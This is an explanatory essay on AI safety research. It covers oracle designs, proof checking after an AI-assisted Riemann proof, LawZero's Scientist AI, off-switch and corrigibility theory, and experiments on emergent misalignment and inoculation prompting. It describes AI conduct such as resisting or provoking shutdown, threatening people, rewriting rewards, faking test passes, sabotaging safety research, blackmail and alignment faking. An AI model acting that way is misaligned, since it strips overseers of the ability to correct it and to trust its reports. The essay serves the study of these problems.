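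Training also might not produce an oracle that behaves as the formula requires. The argument assumes a machine that maximises its reward, and Turner denies that training usually produces one. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, the safest oracle would be blind to every effect of its predictions, but such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and nobody knows how to make it more likely. The paper finds that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones to the extent that they produce this blindness. However, the versions people have some idea how to build are less safe than others they don't know how to build.

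### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can write. This low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that its owners believe can't lead to its release, perhaps only "yes" and "no". If the list $L$ contains companies and the question is which one's shares will do best next week, the reward could be

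$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of companies and $r(o)$ is the rank that the chosen one achieves. With 26 companies, choosing the best earns 1, the second best 0.96 and the worst 0.

People act on this oracle's answer before they score it, so it can help with questions that would be awkward for a counterfactual oracle. For example, a funder choosing a research project to support can fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This judgment can be entirely subjective.

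But naming a company may push up its share price, so self-fulfilling predictions are possible again. A question is safest when its best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The risk is greatest when the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

The limit on length can also fail when people combine answers. Suppose they are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but they need 10 bits to choose among 1,024 possibilities, so they ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is fine if they can check and reward the first half before starting the second oracle. Otherwise, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit when somebody read the whole. A single oracle that cared about its rewards over many questions could do the same, so an oracle must care only about the reward for its current answer.

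Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that a bare "yes" or "no" would get an oracle released. That seems right, but Alice's question about the two policies shows that an oracle can do serious damage without being released. Its owners have to limit both the length of the answer and what depends on it.

### The Riemann hypothesis, checked

Alice's example of a question for her machine has since been answered. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published the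 proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, without a paper setting out the argument.

The checking took about a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after confirming four things:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's main mathematical library.
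- The code compiled without errors, and dozens of people obtained the same exported proof from it.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in the library.
- Several separately written checkers accepted the exported proof.

This is close to Alice's last machine. A powerful and possibly untrustworthy system helped produce something no person could read in full, and much simpler programs determined whether it was accepted. But here a person and a model produced the proof together, and nobody destroyed it afterwards. If they had, mathematicians would know that the hypothesis was true but would have no proof to study. They can now look for the new ideas in it, and the communities' statement expresses the hope that they will explain them.

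The dialogue assumes that the checker is sound, but in practice people have had to work to make checkers sound. In Lean, a small program called the kernel has to approve every proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that very few serious bugs turned up in the kernel for many years. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 there was a short spike of discoveries in the kernel and in other checkers. Some people began to worry that an AI agent would exploit such a bug instead of proving what they had asked for. Breitner says he has not yet seen an agent try this without being told to.

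Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, since a bug in one would probably not be in the others. A public collection now holds 36. Breitner wanted a stronger guarantee. He first tried, with Claude's help, to build a checker that justified each of its own steps in set theory, but it was too slow. He later created con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. Con-leche and one other such checker accepted the Riemann proof. Both worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't have reached them.

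Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. He ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI helped check work that an AI had helped write. This is less of a concern because other people also ran the checks, and the checkers determined whether the proof passed.

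### What a checked proof can do for safety

Bob was right that proving the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't make AI safe, since nobody's plan for controlling an AI depended on that theorem. His estimate that theorem-proving would advance alignment research by only a week or a month seems less reliable, because he assumed that the machine would prove theorems while people thought of the ideas. But MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If models can contribute ideas to alignment theory as well, they could save researchers much more time, but Bob's worry about a machine that makes suggestions would then apply.

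A checker would deal with only part of that worry. It can confirm that a design has the property named in a theorem, but not that this property is the one people need. The Riemann hypothesis was an unusually easy case because experts had already agreed on a precise statement of it. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to do no harm. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises this problem for formally certifying an AI against a safety specification, since a foolproof specification might have to list an exponentially large number of unacceptable behaviours.

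Proofs are more promising for the ordinary software around an AI, where people can often write down exactly what a program should do. For example, people can use Con-leche without trusting its author or the AI whose proofs it checks. Proofs might also help with sandboxes, which have failed because of flaws in their infrastructure.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Most questions people would like to ask an AI can't be answered with a proof. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and his colleagues at LawZero are trying to build an oracle, called Scientist AI, that people could trust with those questions too. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) compare it to pairing a powerful but untrusted prover with a limited but trustworthy verifier. The generator can propose any hypotheses and arguments, however creative or misleading, and the estimator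 judges how probable they are.

The estimator, which LawZero's later work calls the predictor, learns from text that its developers have relabelled. They record the sentence "the Earth is flat" as something a certain person wrote at a certain time. Whether the Earth is flat becomes a separate, hidden variable, and the predictor estimates its probability. If a million more people said that the Earth is flat, the predictor would learn mainly about those people. The developers reserve a second form for facts such as measurements and proved theorems. Users ask their questions in that form, so they get the probability that something is true rather than a guess at what a person would say.

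The developers also keep the effects of the predictor's answers out of its training, a rule they call consequence invariance. They train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after people read a prediction.

Later proposals build Armstrong and O'Rourke's hidden answer into the question itself. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests asking for the probability of an event, assuming that somebody deletes the answer at once. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the predictor gave a particular answer, and repeating this for different answers. For the fictional company, the reply would be 7.8 if the published forecast were 6, and 10.5 if it were 10.5. People could then see that publishing a forecast of 10.5 would make it come true, and decide whether to publish it. If several forecasts would come true, a rule could choose the one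 that commits to the least about the future. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* gives a mathematical argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The kind of harm it considers requires many coordinated errors, or very large ones, such as repeatedly judging the steps of a harmful plan to be safe. Few randomly chosen predictors would make just those errors. The paper sorts predictors into bands by how well they meet the training objective, and writes $R$ for the largest fraction of dangerous ones in any band before training. If training can multiply that fraction by at most $C$, then

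$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C\,R$$

For example, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the risk would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of $C$ and $R$, so the argument depends on how small $C$ and $R$ are. The paper argues that $C$ should be small because nothing in training rewards dangerous predictors for being dangerous. This is plausible, but the paper concedes that its formal version of consequence invariance is hard to test from a system's behaviour.

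The bound covers only dangers that arise from within the predictor, not honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. An honest predictor can also miss a hazard that its data don't reveal. The paper acknowledges that it only partly solves the problem of the diamond in the vault, because a network might hold beliefs that never appear in its written explanations. It argues that such a network would still need a coherent pattern of errors to do serious harm, and would therefore be rare.

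### Whether an oracle stays an oracle

In *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 paper, one commenter objected that the paper separates agents from non-agents too sharply. A program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as somebody treats its top-rated move as its choice. The commenter thought the proposals would push a system away from agency but probably break down at superhuman ability.

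A defender of oracles replied that an agent chooses its outputs to bring about a result, so it will choose different ones if it expects people to respond differently. An oracle's outputs, on this view, depend on a standard such as truth, which stays the same however people respond. The defender set aside self-fulfilling prophecies. This distinction is better than asking whether a machine can physically act, and it could be tested by changing what readers do with the answers and seeing whether the answers change. But the defender assumed that somebody had managed to build the oracle to specification, which Bob doubted at the start.

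*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* warns that someone who asks how to cure cancer might receive a list of steps that includes building an agent to do it. The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting on the world, so one that only observes would fall behind its rivals. This second claim is too strong, because people can run the experiments and give the system the results. Having to wait for those results could still be a real handicap.

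LawZero would first use the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the harm an ordinary AI agent's next action might cause and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The predictor would have to do less as a guardrail than as a replacement for the agent. Introducing an interview with Bengio, Rob Wiblin described the larger commercial difficulty as "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one". He also said critics worry that frontier AI is advancing so fast that the design may arrive too late to matter.

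Bengio's answer, in that interview with 80,000 Hours, is to turn the predictor into an agent. For each possible action, a program would use the predictor to estimate the probability that the action both achieves the user's goal and meets a safety goal, then choose what to do based on those estimates. He acknowledges that a system searching for good actions might find ones that the predictor wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that defeat the safeguards on today's chatbots. His remedy is for the predictor to estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and to reject a question when the answer is unreliable. That should catch mistakes where the predictor has low confidence, but a strong search would tend to find actions where it is both confident and wrong.

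## What did plans for an AI that does not mind being switched off teach?

The obvious plan for stopping an agent that turns out to be confident and wrong is to give it an off switch. This works for a simple program, which can't interfere with the switch. A more capable agent might disable the switch, keep people away from it, talk them out of using it, or build a second agent without one.

The coffee-fetching robot can have a strong reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose its work is worth 10 if it finishes, but there is a 50% chance that somebody presses the off button first and leaves it with 0. If the robot leaves the button alone, the expected value is 5. If it can disable the button by giving up 1, the expected value is 9.

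Designers might penalize the agent for disabling the shutdown button or deceiving people. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that the agent would still have its reason to resist shutdown and would search for methods the penalties don't cover. They compare this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted an agent with no reason to resist.

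### What to pay for a shutdown

Another idea is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but the size of the reward matters. Suppose the robot can give up 1 of its work to cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%, or to raise it to 90%. If shutdown pays 2, leaving the button alone is worth 6, but making a press less likely is worth

$$0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 2 = 8.3$$

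If shutdown pays 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, but making a press more likely is worth

$$0.1 \times 9 + 0.9 \times 20 = 18.9$$

The second mistake may be more dangerous, because a robot that can't reach its own off button might do harm on purpose to get its programmers to press it.

A payment of exactly 10 would work here, but only until the robot's prospects change. If it wins the lottery, it suddenly has more to lose from a shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore examined utility indifference, a technique from their co-author Stuart Armstrong that adjusts the payment as the agent acts. Let $U_N$ be the agent's normal utility function and $U_S$ one that rewards a proper shutdown. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives $U_N$. If somebody does, it receives $U_S + f(a)$, where $a$ is the action it took beforehand and

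$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

The first term of the correction gives the robot the utility it would have expected from carrying on. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If those amounts are 10 and 2, the correction is 8 and the robot gets 10 whether or not the button is pressed. If blocking the button uses up 1 unit of utility, the correction falls to 7 and the robot gets 9 either way, so it leaves the button alone. Once somebody presses the button, the robot shuts down, because the correction depends only on what it has already done and it can gain only by doing well on $U_S$.

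### Two ways indifference fails

Now suppose the robot is writing software to control heavy machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button would take 0.01 off the value of its work. If they don't obey, a shutdown will be a disaster that scores −1,000 on $U_S$. The robot leaves the feature out, because the correction rises to 1,010 and brings its total back to 10, whereas including the feature would give it 9.99. The robot expects the correction to compensate fully for any disaster, however bad, so it won't accept even a tiny loss to make its machines or its successors obey the button.

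A coin toss illustrates the other failure. The robot gets a utility of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected utility from watching the toss is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the robot's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility if the button isn't pressed would be 10. The correction gives a press the same value, so the robot builds the arm because it expects 10 with it and only 5 without it.

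In effect, the robot acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it treats a promise to shut down after bad news as a way of preventing bad news. (The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists building agents that ignore the possibility of shutdown as another approach, and reports that Armstrong found it equivalent to indifference in a certain sense.) An arm and a coin are harmless, but a robot that can't reach its button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever its plans go badly, to make people shut it down.

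These failures show what each item in Soares and colleagues' list of requirements is for. They wanted a utility function that

1. makes the agent shut down when somebody presses the button;
2. gives it no reason to prevent a press;
3. gives it no reason to cause one;
4. lets it build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise makes it pursue its normal goal.

A fixed reward for being switched off violates the second requirement if it is too low and the third if it is too high. Indifference meets the first requirement but fails the fourth completely. The arm set to press the button after heads violates the third, and a robot that removes such an arm violates the second. The fifth requirement rules out incinerator plans, since a machine that is always off would easily meet the other four.

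The fourth and fifth requirements also conflict, because an agent that maintains its switch has to give up some of its normal work, and nobody has said how much. If maintaining the switch always comes first, the agent might use valuable resources to check it repeatedly. Even "shut down" needs a definition, because a robot halfway through constructing a building could endanger people by stopping immediately.

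Soares and colleagues used their button as a small model of correction in general and didn't expect anyone to install it. They wrote that their attempts would "fail in enlightening ways". Later work suggests that the difficulty isn't limited to their formula. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they lose something by doing so.

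*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of environments in which the agent can rewrite its reward. The theorem concerns agents that count the rewritten reward as real, so it doesn't rule out that an agent could meet all five if it judged the future by its present reward function. The paper's solution is to use several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task.

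Readers of Astral Codex Ten discussed a simpler version, an AI that cares about its task only after making sure people can switch it off. They soon had trouble defining "can", because the AI might leave its operators in a room with a working switch but alter their brains so that they never want to use it.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

An agent that is indifferent to being switched off learns nothing when somebody tries to do it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Stuart Russell, proposed that the agent should treat the attempt as information about what the person wants. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to decide whether to stop it.

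Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits, a rational person who knows what they want will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6. In general, if $U$ is the value of the plan, the robot gains

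$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

by waiting. This can never be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The robot leaves its switch alone because the person may know something it doesn't. A random power cut would give it no such reason.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, so this robot should wait as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. A robot that is certain its plan is good has no reason to wait and risk the person making a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will keep its switch only if it is uncertain.

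Designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then have no basis for choosing which plans to propose. This problem is worse when the robot has more plans to choose from.

The game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

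| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even an assistant with exactly the user's goals should sometimes act without asking a perfectly rational user. An assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to ask. Giving the user more information can make the best assistant ask less often.

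Bypassing the user in this example benefits the user, so it isn't a failure by the game's standard. It would be a failure if the assistant were wrong about what the user wants, which is when an off switch matters most.

### When the robot's idea of people is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, works through such a case. A robot can do a safe job worth 1 or a risky one that is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what its owner wants. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the robot read the −50 as 54. The faulty robot takes the risky job whatever its owner says, and it ignores a command to shut down because stopping would earn it 0 and it expects the job to earn 2 or 54. The owner loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the robot could gain the rest of the time.

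Carey then hard-wires the robot to obey the shutdown command. The owner can now ask for the safe job and shut the robot down if it does the other job. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can avoid the place where the button works, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot stop, and a simple form of indifference succeeds only if the robot loses something by avoiding the button. If the robot can gain a little by reusing the button's parts, indifference fails.

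People install an off switch in case everything else goes wrong, but the robot in the game defers only if its designers got its beliefs about people roughly right. Carey would prefer a shutdown command that depends on one small, verified piece of code.

MIRI raised a related objection, the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people try to switch it off, it asks them what the colour is, and once they answer, it no longer needs them.

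In the earlier game, waiting for a fallible person was worth $6 - 10e$. If the robot can find out for itself whether the plan is worth 10 or −10, perhaps by watching people, it can expect the full 6, so any chance of human error makes deferring worse. The robot has a reason to protect itself now even if it only expects to learn the answer later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning at all, or might doubt that it would learn people's real preferences.

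Russell replied that the paperclip AI could be certain of something so absurd only if its designers had ruled out the truth from the start. An AI that began with a broad range of possibilities would act cautiously and ask permission. Even "do nothing and keep observing" is an action, and the AI should give people a chance to stop it unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. If the AI's final idea of what people want were 0.1% off, people might still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

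Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected that any learning rule people currently know how to write would end up far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people could trust to run things, but that AI still wouldn't let them switch it off or edit the rule.

Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong idea of human values that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty about human values doesn't provide a dependable off switch, since the robot loses its reason to defer as it learns. Whether this leads to disaster depends on how wrong the learned values are, which the game can't settle. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that researchers have disagreed about whether a robot's refusal to defer is desirable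 or a flaw.

The game also does not predict what training will produce. *The Veto Variable* takes seriously Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility stable. In experiments, some recent language models have interfered with their own shutdown while others have complied, and the wording of their instructions made a large difference.

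### A robot that wants to be switched off

In August 2026, *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*, a post on the blog Slime Mold Time Mold, proposed abandoning both indifference and uncertainty and making the AI want to die. The post draws on a list of reward hacking examples that DeepMind's safety researchers compiled. An agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. Another died on purpose in Bubble Bobble because the game would bring it back somewhere more useful. In a simulation of evolution, creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves.

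The post argues that death is an easy goal to specify and test for, since people can give the AI the means to end itself and see whether it does. An AI that wants to die and can reach its off button also has no need to seek power. To get work from it, its owners would make dying slightly inconvenient and promise to switch it off when it finishes. The post calls this "Meeseeks alignment", after creatures in the cartoon *Rick and Morty* that find existence painful and vanish once they complete a task.

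The examples support the plan less well than they seem to. The agents used death to protect a score, return to the game or gain energy, and none of them was trying to stop existing. The examples therefore show that agents will exploit death when it helps them carry on.

The idea isn't as stupid as the title claims. The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) had already made a serious case for nearly the same plan in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. They suggest putting the shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open only by breaking cryptographic codes, and offering the AI access to the button in return for work. If the AI secretly learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off. The button then works as a tripwire for a dangerous ability, without anyone having to watch for it.

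They also argue that shutdown is an unusually easy goal to finish with. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips may keep recounting them forever, using more and more resources, because it can never be sure that it has succeeded. An AI that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure.

This advantage depends on the shutdown being permanent. The blog also suggests a milder version, in which the AI can put itself to sleep and loses points for every second it is awake. But to make sure it stayed asleep, the AI might first build a secure chamber, post robot guards and kill everyone who could wake it. Goldstein and Robinson similarly warn that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might set up defences first.

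Training could also teach the AI to value pressing the button rather than shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it, which is another case of wireheading. The tripwire would also fail to catch an AI that pretended to want shutdown until its owners released it.

Threats are a more direct problem, and Soares and colleagues had rejected shutdown-seeking agents partly because of them. An AI that threatens people to get money risks being switched off, which would normally spoil its plans. But if the AI wants to be shut down, people who sensibly respond to its threat by switching it off are rewarding it. The AI may even have a reason to do some damage first, to show that it is serious.

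Goldstein and Robinson see this as a sign that people have designed the AI's surroundings badly. If an AI that should be drawing cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers can shut it down and adjust the next version. They might also use a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power until it is barely running and can no longer manipulate anyone, so that it reaches its goal more slowly by misbehaving than by working.

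That is a good answer when the worst outcome is a disturbing picture, but a much weaker one when the first threat could kill people, because there may be no harmless failure to learn from. Hard tasks are especially risky under the blog's own conditions. The AI must find its task easier than killing itself, and killing itself easier than killing its owners. As the task gets harder, the owners have to make suicide harder too, which leaves less room to keep violence the hardest option. In the cartoon, a Meeseeks whose task is too difficult may decide to kill the person who set it.

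The fourth requirement is a problem here too. An AI told to make paperclips before it can shut down might build helpers that don't want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect the AI to make its helpers shutdown-seeking for safety, as people would. But an AI that cares only about its own shutdown has no obvious reason to care what its helpers do once it is off. It may also resist attempts to replace its goal, in which case its owners could switch it off but not correct it.

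Goldstein and Robinson suggest that developers could use shutdown-seeking AIs to test their methods, then build AIs with other goals for everyday use. This would spare customers an AI that tries to manipulate them into switching it off, but the AIs customers used would not have the tripwire.

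## What happens when a bad training plan is carried out on purpose?

People can argue for years about how an AI would treat its off switch without training one to find out. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) spent more than a hundred pages on whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. His subjective estimate was about a 25% chance for a goal-directed AI somewhat more capable than humans and trained by ordinary methods. He ended with a list of experiments that might improve that estimate.

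One idea on the list was the model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault so they can study the fault. The name comes from biology, where researchers study an animal that is easy to work with and hope the findings apply to another animal. In AI, researchers carry out a training plan they expect to go wrong and measure how it goes wrong.

The comparison with biology is imperfect because biologists can check their findings against the animal they care about, but nobody yet has the dangerous future model. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) therefore prefer model organisms whose fault arises in a way a real developer could plausibly cause by accident.

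### How a narrow fault spreads

In 2024 Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks it could game, starting with flattery and progressing to more serious gaming. The model occasionally went on to rewrite its own reward function, which nobody had trained it to do. This was wireheading in the strict sense, though the researchers had built the setting to make it possible.

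A year later, in *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a fault could spread much further. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model extra training on specialised examples. In each example, the assistant answered a request for code with code that had a security flaw, and didn't mention the flaw. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this spread from narrow training to broad misbehaviour emergent misalignment.

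*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code, and the model stayed well behaved, so training on code wasn't the cause. In the other, the assistant gave the same flawed code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching a class, and that model also seemed well behaved. The flawed code made the model misbehave only when the assistant appeared to have no good reason for writing it.

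GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% when the questions were reworded to resemble coding tasks. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained on bad advice, with rates of 26.8% for medical, 34.5% for financial and 27.3% for sports advice on questions outside those subjects. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment even with harmless examples, by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

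### Cheating in realistic training

No sensible company would fine-tune its assistant on sabotaged code, but companies do train models on coding tasks that accidentally reward cheating. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of whether learning to cheat on such tasks also makes models misbehave elsewhere. They used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where cheating was possible. To make sure the models knew how to cheat, they either described the tricks in the instructions or first trained the models on invented articles about them. One trick is to end the program before any tests run, so that it appears to have passed.

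The models learned to cheat, and then also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better aligned than they were. Safety training on chat-like conversations eliminated the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the problem solved. But Dubiński and colleagues recount that up to 70% of the misbehaviour remained on some tests in which the models carried out tasks as agents.

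Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because they had neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt it with openly available models. Their models reliably learned to cheat but didn't reliably become misaligned. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand AI trading if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but it misbehaved in only 4% of trials in another test, where it could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system. When the same training was run a second time, the rates were 39% and 10%.

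Golechha and colleagues compared these models with models trained the same way but with the cheats disabled. Some of the comparison models also became more misaligned, which made the effect of cheating harder to establish. The researchers also had to correct the tests, which had counted gibberish and confused answers from small models as misaligned.

Another attempt, Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found almost no misalignment. They trained two capable open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a wide variety of coding tasks and let them discover the cheats for themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. On tasks designed so that no single trick would always work, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. But both models scored about zero on Anthropic's six misalignment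 tests, except for one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before the training.

Both models could become broadly misaligned, and did when fine-tuned on bad examples using Betley's method. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that varied training taught them a set of tricks instead of a general character. They also suggest that the invented articles in the earlier studies may have taught models to treat reward hacking as a single trait that belongs to a malicious character. They acknowledge that their own training may simply have been too short or too narrow.

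Negative results like this one may be more common than they look. A commenter on *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way. If such failures are common, the published studies make the effect look easier to produce than it is.

The effect also occurs outside Anthropic. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open model, on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Learning to cheat can therefore make a model broadly worse, but researchers don't yet understand the details that determine whether it does.

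### Giving a model permission to cheat

One remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried sounds like a bad alignment plan. They left the faulty tasks unchanged, kept rewarding the models for cheating, and told them during training that cheating was acceptable. The models still cheated, but their broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. Anthropic has said it has begun using the technique to train Claude.

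The technique is called inoculation prompting. In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to a set of short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. To teach it the capitals but not the Spanish, the trainers put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example, train as usual, and remove the instruction afterwards. The model then almost never answers in Spanish but still often uses capitals. If the instruction mentions capitals instead, the model learns the Spanish but not the capitals.

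They did the same with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. When the instruction was removed after training, the models were misaligned far less often than models trained without it. They still had the narrow habit from the examples, such as writing insecure code, because the instruction described malice and not that habit.

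A second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), had the same idea at the same time. In *Inoculation Prompting*, they trained a small model only on programs that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test, and added instructions asking for this cheating. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs than it had before training, apparently because it had learned some proper coding from the cheating programs. Irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding the programming language C#, worked much worse. This rules out the explanation that any change of instructions between training and use would have been enough.

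The later replications also produced conflicting results on inoculation. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, inoculated models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. In the UK institute's experiment, models trained with inoculation prompts showed the most misalignment on two of the tests. Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that low rates and wide error bars made it hard to conclude much from this result.

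### Why permission might help

Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising. Training changes a model more when an example surprises it. As a simplified case, suppose that a model chooses only between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish a probability $p$. The loss for a Spanish example is $-\ln p$. If $z$ is the model's score for Spanish relative to English, then

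$$-\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

is how hard the example pushes that score up. Without the instruction, $p$ might be 0.01, and the push is 0.99. With it, $p$ might be 0.95, and the push falls to 0.05. The model has almost no need to become a Spanish speaker, because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish. It doesn't account for the capitals, so the model still has to learn those.

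Several results fit this account. An instruction that described the model as writing code with subtle errors prevented emergent misalignment, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the instruction "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar attempt with Alice, who used capitals, worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brought out a fault before training, the better it tended to prevent the model from learning that fault, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings.

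One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. None of the instructions made the small coding model cheat before training, probably because it hadn't yet learned to follow instructions, but they still worked as inoculations. The cheating must have been about as surprising with an instruction as without it, at least at the start. The model may have learned to follow the instructions during training, but in that case the initial surprise can't be the full explanation.

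MacDiarmid and colleagues give more weight to what the model has learned to associate with cheating. Internet text associates cheating with bad characters, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions may also pick up those characters' other traits. A model with permission to cheat is only following instructions. The educational version of the insecure code experiment also fits this explanation.

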